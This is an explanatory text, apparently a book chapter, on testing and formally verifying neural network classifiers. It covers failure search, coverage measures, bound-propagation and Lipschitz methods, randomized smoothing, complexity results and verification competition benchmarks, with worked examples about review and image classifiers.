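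Changing the product's name in a review can change the correct label. The remark about the two-day battery needs one label for a phone and the other for a smoke alarm. If the shop's staff assumed that the label should never change with the name, and tested for this, a classifier that gave both reviews the same label would pass the test but be wrong about one of them.

Staff can deal with this by reading a random sample of the pairs. If the relation is false for a share r of them, the lower bound on the share of wrong outputs drops from v/2 to (v − r)/2. With 20.8% violations and r = 5%, at least 7.9% of the outputs are wrong. The relation saves most of the labelling work, but people still have to judge whether it holds.

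### Automatic search for failures

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for a random sample to include some. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes programs trained to navigate mazes. The programs performed as well as people on average, and random sampling almost never produced a maze on which they were likely to fail. A directed search found such mazes, including some very simple ones. In this line of work, searches took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed.

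Jia and colleagues searched for pictures of ten kinds of animal that a classifier would mislabel. They began with 20 written descriptions per animal, and an image generator turned each into pictures. A program then kept, combined and altered the descriptions whose pictures the target classifier most often got wrong. After eight rounds, the program had produced descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", whose pictures the classifier got wrong more than 84% of the time. CLIP correctly classified 38% of the pictures made this way. SigLIP 2, a newer family of models, did better on nearly all of the study's tests.

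The search labels each picture with the animal in its description, so it also favours descriptions that the generator draws badly. Jia and colleagues used CLIP rather than people to score whether the pictures still matched the animal. Someone has to look at the failures before counting them, as with the ImageNet images that every classifier gets wrong.

Resistance to one kind of failure does not carry over to others. Versions of CLIP trained to withstand tiny changes to pixels did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. Recht and colleagues had earlier found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand such changes lost about as much accuracy on the new images as other networks with the same score on the original test set.

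Testers can also use search to choose which inputs people label. Marijan and Gotlieb describe DeepGini, which ranks inputs higher when the classifier gives several labels similar scores. This finds errors with less labelling, but it will miss a sarcastic review that the classifier labels positive with high confidence. Testers can't use the resulting labels to estimate accuracy, because the method selects difficult inputs.

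### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by the share of the code the tests run. A 2017 system called DeepXplore introduced a similar measure for neural networks, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates.

Full coverage is weak evidence that a classifier is correct. For example, a network might have two ReLU units, one that counts the positive words in a review and one that counts the negative words, and output "positive" if the first count is higher. The reviews "great kettle" and "broken kettle" together activate both units, so testing on them gives 100% coverage. The network classifies both correctly, but it also classifies "not a great kettle" as positive.

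Researchers have found the same in practice. Marijan and Gotlieb cite work showing that it is easy to build a set of tests with full neuron coverage for a network that trivial changes to the input can still fool. Stricter measures count combinations of units, but 1,000 units that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰¹ combinations, which is too many to test. The evidence is against using coverage to judge whether the shop has tested enough, though coverage may still help steer a search towards new behaviour. TensorFuzz, which randomly alters inputs and uses a kind of coverage as a guide, did better than random testing.

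Mutation testing measures test quality more directly. The tester deliberately damages the training data, retrains the network and checks whether the test set reveals the damage. For example, the shop could relabel all sarcastic training reviews as positive. If the retrained classifier scored as well as before, the test set would contain too little sarcasm. Marijan and Gotlieb note, however, that faults added on purpose may not resemble real ones.

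### Bounds from below and from above

Even a good search for failures gives only a lower bound on how many there are, as Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out. If the shop finds 50 reviews that its classifier gets wrong, the real number could still be 10⁹⁰. Finding none is weak evidence that none exist, because the search may have been poor. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

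This is compatible with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the error rate after a run of correct answers, because the two claims are about different quantities. Let F be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Goodfellow and Papernot are concerned with how many inputs F contains. The rule of three uses the random sample to bound the probability that an input drawn from D, the stream of real reviews, falls in F. F can contain an enormous number of texts and still have a tiny probability under D, because customers will never write most of them.

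Goodfellow and Papernot mention statistical guarantees for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, but say these are often too conservative for engineers to use. That criticism applies to guarantees computed from the training data, which must account for every classifier that training might have produced. A bound computed from a fresh held-out sample is much tighter because it only has to cover the one finished classifier.

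A bound of this kind can even survive a limited shift. Suppose the new distribution Q makes no input more than k times as likely as it was under D. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs in F gives:

Pr[x in F], with x from Q ≤ k × Pr[x in F], with x from D

If sarcastic reviews rise from 5% to 30% of the total and nothing else about the reviews changes, k is 6. The old error rate was 4.35%, so the new one is at most 6 × 4.35% = 26.1%. The actual new rate is 11.1%, well within the bound. If the shop starts selling something new, its reviews may include texts that had no chance of appearing before. Then no value of k is large enough, and the shop needs a new sample.

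Attacks are the extreme case, because an attacker who finds one failing input can send it every time. To rule out failing inputs within a stated region, the shop would need a proof that covers every input in that region.

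## How a proof about a network's output is built

Verification researchers usually write a network's formal specification as two conditions. P describes the inputs it covers, and Q describes what must be true of the output. If f is the function that the network computes, the verification problem is to decide whether

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true.

A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets P but breaks Q, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Finding one disproves the property, and establishing that none exists proves it.

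### Choosing the two conditions

P and Q are easiest to write when the inputs are physical quantities. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied their verifier of the same name to 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The inputs include the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and the outputs are scores for five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". In one property, P describes an aircraft straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching, and Q forbids the advice "clear of conflict". The verifier proved this property for all 42 networks they tried.

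Even here, a specification can be wrong. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Bollig lists other properties of the same form. A fairness property requires a loan decision to stay the same when only sensitive details, such as gender, change. An equivalence property requires two networks to give the same label throughout a region, so that a small one can safely replace a large one.

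### Local robustness as the standard property

Nobody can write a Q that means "this photograph has the right label", so verifiers usually try to prove local robustness instead. Katz and colleagues write the permitted distance as δ and require the network to give the same label to x and to every x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ.

The left-hand side is the largest change in any single number of the input. Suppose the charity's network labels a photograph "fox". P then requires every pixel value to stay within δ of its original value, and Q requires "fox" to score higher than every other label. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and δ is 2, each of the 150,528 values has up to five settings. The number of images in the region can then have about 105,000 digits, so nobody could test them all.

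Vorobyov and Ilyushin call this the most widely studied property. One reason is that P and Q are simple inequalities, and the same definition works for any image classifier. Another is that people agree such small changes preserve the label. Changing each pixel by two brightness levels does not turn a fox into a dog, so one human label applies to the whole region. The property is also worth checking because slight changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. For reviews, the shop would have to choose another kind of small change, such as replacing words with synonyms, and people agree less about which replacements preserve the label.

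Local robustness can't hold at every image. A classifier that uses both "fox" and "dog" has to switch between them somewhere, and at that border an arbitrarily small change can alter the label. Verifiers therefore check the property around particular photographs. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which covers all inputs and requires only that nearby inputs get similar scores. To check it, a verifier has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

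### A proof by hand

Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers is small enough to verify on paper. Written out in full, it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. We want to prove that the output is at least 0.5. Anyone who knows what the network computes can see that this is true, but a verifier has only the weights. The simplest method is to work out the range of each unit in turn:

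1. x₁ − x₂ is between 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Both ends are positive, so the first ReLU changes nothing.
2. x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the second ReLU changes nothing either.
3. −x₂ is always negative, so the third ReLU returns 0.
4. The output is therefore between 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the output is at least 0.5. The lower bound of 0.4 comes from setting x₂ to 0.3 in the first unit and to 0.1 in the second, but x₂ must have the same value in both units for any single input.

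One remedy is to split the region in half. If x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the first unit is between 0.4 and 0.7. If x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.3, the first unit is between 0.3 and 0.6. In both cases the output is between 0.5 and 0.9. Every input is in one of the two halves, so the proof is complete.

The other remedy is to keep the formulas instead of replacing them with numbers. In this region the first unit equals x₁ − x₂, the second equals x₂ and the third equals 0. They add up to x₁, so the output's exact range is 0.6 to 0.8.

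### Interval propagation

The first method, interval propagation, works for networks of any size. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input, then calculates limits for each layer from those of the layer before. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses an input's lower limit where the weight is positive and its upper limit where the weight is negative. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can apply it directly to both limits.

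Computing interval bounds takes only a few times as much work as running the network. But the method treats the inputs to each layer as if they could vary independently, so the error can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds in parts of some test networks. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six layers. The looser bounds were still correct, but bounds that wide would rarely show whether a property holds.

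### Linear bounds and CROWN

Keeping the formulas was easy in the worked example because every ReLU was always on or always off. It is harder when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. Suppose x₁ is now between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5, and we want to prove that the output is at most 0.8. The difference z = x₁ − x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.5, so the first ReLU sometimes returns z and sometimes returns 0, and no single linear formula describes its output over the whole range.

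CROWN, a method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), encloses such a unit between two straight lines. If z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's graph over this range. CROWN works backwards from the output, substituting one layer's lines into the next, until it has bounds that are linear in the original inputs. It can then read off the largest and smallest values over the region.

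In the example, l is −0.1 and u is 0.5, so the upper line is (5/6)(z + 0.1). Adding x₂ for the second unit gives

output ≤ (5/6)x₁ + (1/6)x₂ + 1/12.

The right-hand side is largest when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, which gives about 0.833. Interval propagation gives 1.0. CROWN's bound is much closer to the true maximum of 0.8, but it still doesn't prove the property.

The lower bound depends on λ. With λ = 0, the output is at least x₂, and so at least 0.3. With λ = 1, it is at least x₁, and so at least 0.4, its exact minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope of every uncertain unit to find the tightest bound it can.

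### Branch and bound

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem, as we did with x₂. It often splits on a ReLU instead of an input, which produces two smaller problems, one in which the unit is on and one in which it is off. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this step.

In the example, if z is at least 0, the output is z + x₂, which equals x₁ and is at most 0.8. If z is negative, the first ReLU returns 0 and the output is x₂, which is at most 0.5. Both cases satisfy the property, so it holds for the whole region.

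Branch and bound repeats these steps. The verifier computes bounds for a case, drops the case if the bounds prove the property, and splits it again if they don't. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there, and linear programming can determine exactly whether the property holds.

Interval propagation and CROWN are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved. But they aren't complete, because they sometimes end with "unknown". Branch and bound is both sound and complete. Given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample, but it may have to handle up to 2ⁿ cases for a network with n ReLUs.

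Much of the research aims to avoid splits. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the key idea of Reluplex is to delay them. Reluplex gives every unit a trial value, even if some of these values break the ReLU rule, and then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Newer verifiers rely more on computing power. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024, can compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

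A method's soundness on paper also depends on exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. Reluplex regularly checked its accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it became too large, but this gives a weaker guarantee than a strict proof. Katz and colleagues suggested repeating the final calculations in exact arithmetic or producing proofs that another program could check.

### Lipschitz certificates

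A verifier can avoid following individual units if it knows how fast the output can change. Suppose a two-label classifier answers "positive" when f(x) is above zero and "negative" when it is below. Let K be a number such that, for any two inputs,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖,

where the distance is now the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) one. K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most Kr, so the score can't reach zero until r is at least |f(x)|/K. The label is therefore the same for all inputs closer than this. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extend the method to many labels by comparing the labels separately and taking the smallest distance.

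Once a good K is known, computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division. A simple way to get a K is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance and multiply these factors. In Bollig's maximum network, they are 1.85 for the first layer and 1.73 for the last, which gives a K of 3.2. But the larger of two numbers can never change by more than the distance the input moves, so the smallest valid K is 1.

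Suppose we label an input "high" if this network's output is above 0.5. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the output is 0.7, so the margin is 0.2. With K = 3.2, the certified distance is about 0.06, less than a third of the true distance of 0.2. In a network with dozens of layers, the product can be so large that the certificate is useless.

Hu and colleagues solve this by changing the network rather than the verifier. They train networks whose weight tables preserve distances, so each layer has a constant of 1 and the product of these constants stays at 1. This has let them build networks with one to two billion weights, but they had to give up some common components. They replaced attention, for instance, which most language models use to combine information from different words, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. The charity couldn't simply apply their method to a network it had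 already bought.

A small K alone does not guarantee robustness. If a developer divides all the scores by 100, both K and the margin shrink by a factor of 100, so the certified distance stays the same.

### Randomized smoothing

Another method, randomized smoothing, needs no access to the weights. Hu and colleagues describe it as averaging a classifier's predictions under added noise. For each photograph, the charity's software makes thousands of copies, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, which is a new classifier, and not to the original network.

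The guarantee is possible because moving a photograph slightly barely changes the collection of noisy copies around it. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies get the label "fox", with p above one half, then "fox" remains the winner for every photograph within a Euclidean distance of

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

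The charity can't try every noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "fox". An exact binomial bound gives a p of at least 98.6% with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.986) is about 2.2, so the certified distance is about 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1. Even if the classifier labelled all 10,000 copies "fox", the distance would be only about 1.6, because a finite sample can't prove that p is 100%.

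The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random noise gave a misleading estimate. The result is therefore a statistical guarantee about every photograph in the region, which is weaker than a proof but much stronger than testing a few altered photographs. Each time the charity uses the classifier, it also needs 10,000 runs to certify one label.

A change of distance 1.1, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, moves each by only 0.0028, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels. The same distance also allows a single value to change from 0 to 1. A certificate therefore means little unless the distance measure is also given.

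### Why verification is NP-complete

These methods are either incomplete or potentially very slow, for a mathematical reason. Katz and colleagues argued that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP.

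The argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network represents "not a" by 1 − a, and "a or b or c" by

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

The result for each clause is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The last layer adds up these results, so with k clauses the output is k exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause. A verifier that could quickly determine whether the output can reach k could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

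The construction has to stop the network from receiving fractions. Take the two clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A", which can't both be true. If A is 0.5, both formulas return 1, and the output is 2 as if the clauses were satisfied. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to allow only values very close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these units let other values through. They repaired the proof with

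ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also fixed the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. The original argument relied on running a proposed counterexample through the network, which is quick only if the counterexample's numbers don't have too many digits, and it had not ruled out longer numbers. Sälzer and Lange instead start from a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a counterexample that fits the list if one exists. Verification is therefore quick for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many other units they have.

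Simplifying the networks in other ways doesn't make the problem much easier. It is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard if the weights and constants can take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

### What NP-completeness means in practice

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can quickly settle every property of every ReLU network. (Here P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, not the condition on the inputs.) A better algorithm or a faster computer could still verify many more networks than today's tools can, but some would still take too long to verify.

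The hard cases in the proof are networks built to encode logic puzzles, so the result does not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. The charity wants to check a trained network in a small region around a photograph. In such a region many ReLUs are always on or always off, and the verifier does not need to consider both cases for those ReLUs.

Each aircraft network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. But to prove the property about an approaching aircraft, Reluplex needed only 52,080 splits across all 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

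The time a proof takes still rises steeply with the size of the region. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 but took about four hours with δ = 0.1. It timed out on another property that covers a large range of inputs. Image classifiers have far more units than these networks, so even if only a small share of their ReLUs are uncertain, there can be too many cases to check.

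Incomplete methods avoid exponential running time because they can return "unknown". This makes CROWN, an incomplete method, usable on networks where branch and bound would take too long, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether the network is fragile or the bounds are loose.

Bollig proves that an algorithm can check any property of a ReLU network written in a broad logical language, though it may take a very long time. If the network may also use certain smooth activation functions, the problem becomes equivalent to one that Alfred Tarski posed about arithmetic with exponentials. Bollig lists Tarski's problem as unsolved, so it is not clear whether such an algorithm exists for these networks.

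### Recurrent networks and undecidability

No algorithm can answer certain questions about some networks that read text. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, after each word, so it can read texts of any length. Bollig considers whether any text gets a score of at least one half. For the shop, the question would be whether any possible review makes the network answer "positive". This question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every recurrent network.

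The proof shows that recurrent networks can simulate probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it has just read. The network's hidden state stores the probability that the automaton is in each state. When a new letter arrives, weighted sums compute the new probabilities, and the ReLUs set to zero the probability of any state that the letter can't lead to. The last layer then checks whether the probability of ending in an accepting state is high enough. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some text reaches a given probability of acceptance. An algorithm that could decide whether a recurrent network accepts at least one text would also answer this question for automata, so no such algorithm can exist.

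The result assumes texts of unlimited length and numbers of unlimited precision. If the shop accepts only reviews of up to 500 words, the number of possible reviews is finite. A real computer also stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so the hidden state has only finitely many possible values. With either limit, a program could in principle answer the shop's question, though checking every case would not be feasible in practice.

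### Stable and unstable networks with the same error

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* that for some tasks an accurate and stable network exists, but a developer can't distinguish it from an unstable one by minimising error. Developers therefore can't always avoid hard proofs by training a network this way.

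For example, suppose each input is one number, every negative example is 0 and every positive example is 1. One classifier answers "positive" when 0.01x − 0.01 is at least zero, and another when 0.01x − 0.005 is at least zero. They differ by only 0.005 in one constant, and neither makes any errors. But the first changes its answer if a positive example drops from 1 to 0.999, while the second keeps its answer for any change smaller than 0.5.

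The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs and layers. For a large family of data distributions, there is a network that labels all the training and test examples correctly but is unstable on nearly half of them. With 2,000 examples in total, the probability that at least 900 are unstable is above 99.99%. A tiny random change to an input of n numbers alters the label of an unstable example with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Yet a stable network with the same layout also labels every example correctly, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one.

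This is a serious objection to choosing a network by its test score alone, but a weaker one to verification, which can sometimes distinguish the two classifiers. In the one-number example, K is 0.01 for both. At a positive example, the first has a margin of 0 and a certified distance of 0, while the second has a margin of 0.005 and a certified distance of 0.5. The theorem also uses distributions constructed so that data can lie exactly on a network's decision boundary, and it doesn't show how often real photographs do.

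Bastounis and colleagues also show that a network can be provably stable on all the training and test examples and still be unstable on a future one. They conclude that keeping this risk low would require certifying the network on a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ordinary use seems to require fewer, because the charity can use a random sample to estimate the share of future photographs that would receive a certificate, just as it estimates accuracy. To show that the failure rate is extremely low, though, the charity would need as many examples as it would for any other test.

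The charity could also run the verifier on each new photograph as it arrives. A successful proof would cover that photograph and its neighbours, but it still wouldn't show that their label is right.

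## What has been proved about image and text classifiers

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools attempted 25 sets of problems, known as benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a property such as local robustness around one photograph, and a time limit for proving the property or finding a counterexample.

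All the tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool that guessed had to be right about 94% of the time to break even. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021.

### Network size and the share of problems solved

The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on six benchmarks for text and images.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
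|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Reduced vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs | 1 to 2 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
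| VGG16 (1,000 kinds) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The largest network, VGG16, was easier to verify than some smaller ones. This image classifier from 2014 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems. Some let only one pixel change, while others let every pixel change. When few inputs can vary, most ReLUs stay on or stay off, so the verifier has few cases to consider. The rules also allowed an average of up to 20 minutes for each VGG16 problem, compared with 100 seconds for each transformer problem.

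Transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, and such products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, limited its transformers to two or three layers. These small transformers label about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the best ordinary network that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 scored 98.4%.

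For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the team removed images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the share solved would probably be higher on a random sample of images. For the transformers, it also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample.

A property also counts as "solved" when the verifier finds a counterexample, which means that the classifier failed. Two of the three traffic-sign networks recognise over 95% of German signs, but α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 properties and found counterexamples to 43. Nine of the properties allow each pixel value to change by only one brightness level, and at least seven of those nine are false.

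### Results from 2026

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. On CIFAR-100 its share rose from 64.5% to 80%, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. The two years may have used different images, so part of the rise could be chance.

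The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers. Two researchers built it in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the program. Developing a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes years of specialist programming, so these tools may improve quickly.

### Certified training

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's scores in a region around each training image. It then adjusts the weights so that, according to these bounds, the correct label scores highest throughout the region.

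Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies as labelled and that a verifier proves locally robust at a stated distance. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images | Largest change per value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
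|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At two levels, the wide CIFAR-10 network looks less robust than the standard one, but this may only be because the verifier ran out of time more often on it. If every unfinished proof had succeeded, the wide network's certified accuracy would have been 74.6% and the standard network's 72.6%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

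The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, after spending about 35 days of computing on them without a result. The 2026 competition included 60 problems from these networks, 36 of which had already timed out or taken more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger obstacle for most buyers. Even for changes of two levels, the better network mislabels about 15% of CIFAR-10 images, and for changes of eight levels it mislabels over 40%.

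### LipNeXt

The Lipschitz method avoids the long search for a proof. Hu and colleagues used it to certify LipNeXt, a network with up to two billion weights whose design keeps K, the bound on how fast the scores can change, at 1. They trained one version for each of two Euclidean distances on ImageNet:

| Distance | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

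Both distances are very small. Suppose a photograph has 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. A distance of 36/255 allows 1,296 of those values to change by one brightness level (1/255) each, or a single value to change by 36 levels. A distance of 1 allows 65,025 values to change by one level each. It is too small to turn one black pixel white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and so needs a distance of √3, or about 1.7.

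The strongest ordinary networks in the *DINOv3* comparison score 88% to 89% on ImageNet. If the charity's task were similar, the charity would give up more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for the smaller distance and more than 45 for the larger one. Part of that gap arises because the ordinary networks first learned from much larger collections of images. Hu and colleagues leave training on such collections to future work.

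The gap is much narrower on the small images of CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt network with 512 million weights, trained with extra images from an image generator, reached 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255. Its certified accuracy fell to 55.8% at three times that distance.

People would hardly notice changes this small, so if a classifier matched human judgement, its certified accuracy would nearly equal its accuracy. The losses therefore seem to come from current methods rather than from the task.

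### What the special design costs

Keeping K at 1 restricts what each layer can do. To make its bound on K as tight as possible, LipNeXt uses operations that preserve the distance between any two inputs. Many image classifiers use convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours using the same few weights everywhere, and most convolutions don't preserve distance. For example, averaging each pixel with the one beside it turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into all zeros, so the network can't distinguish that pattern from a blank image.

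Hu and colleagues prove that, for images that wrap round at their edges, a convolution on a single channel (one number per position) preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with distance-preserving weight matrices. Without the shifts, a smaller version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network had no other way to combine information from neighbouring positions.

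Training time is a smaller problem. An earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million weights took 5.3 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors. The two-billion-weight version of LipNeXt has about 40 times as many weights but took only 17.8 minutes per pass, after adjusting for its use of two such machines.

On 400 of ImageNet's categories, making the layers four times as wide also raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made no real difference.

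The proofs for VGG16 and LipNeXt are good evidence that a network's size alone does not rule out proving it robust. VGG16's proofs depended partly on regions that were easy to verify, and LipNeXt's on a restricted design, so neither result lets the charity certify a large, accurate network that it already owns.

### How researchers verify a sentence classifier

A verifier works on a region of numbers, but customers write reviews in words, so the first problem in verifying a review classifier is choosing the region. The safeNLP benchmark uses a method for doing this from *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024). One of the benchmark's two classifiers recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other handles medical questions. Casadio and colleagues chose these tasks because earlier research had mostly used IMDB film reviews, which have little to do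 with safety.

The method builds a region around each sentence as follows:

1. A program makes variants of the sentence by changing characters and words, and a language model rewrites the whole sentence.
2. Sentence-BERT, a network that represents sentences as numbers, supplies an embedding for every variant. In safeNLP, each embedding has 30 numbers.
3. For each of the 30 positions, the program finds the smallest and largest value among the variants. These limits define a box.
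4. During training, the program searches the boxes for points that the classifier gets wrong and adjusts the weights to correct them.
5. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in each box.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three variants of a sentence were at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.7). The box would run from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second. It would include the corner (0.3, 0.7), although no variant is there. A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, and the verifier has to cover all of them.

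### The embedding gap

Sentences with nearby embeddings can differ in meaning. "The kettle is good" and "The kettle is not good" share a topic and nearly all their words, so a network may well place them close together. A paraphrase that uses entirely different words may be much further away. Most points in a box in the embedding space are probably not the embedding of any sentence. Researchers call this mismatch between regions of the embedding space and meanings the embedding gap.

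On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647 of the 1,080 boxes (60%), even though the classifiers had been trained on such boxes. But each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it, so these results don't show that the classifiers would mislabel anything a person might write.

The 433 proofs are also of limited use. Running the classifier on the listed variants would establish the same result for them in a fraction of a second, so each proof adds information only about other sentences whose embeddings fall in its box. If "The kettle is not good" were in a box built around "The kettle is good", the proof would guarantee that the classifier would label it wrongly.

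Casadio and colleagues therefore measure both how often new rewordings fall inside the boxes and what share of the boxes a verifier can verify. A larger box contains more rewordings, but it is harder to verify and more likely to include a sentence that means something else.

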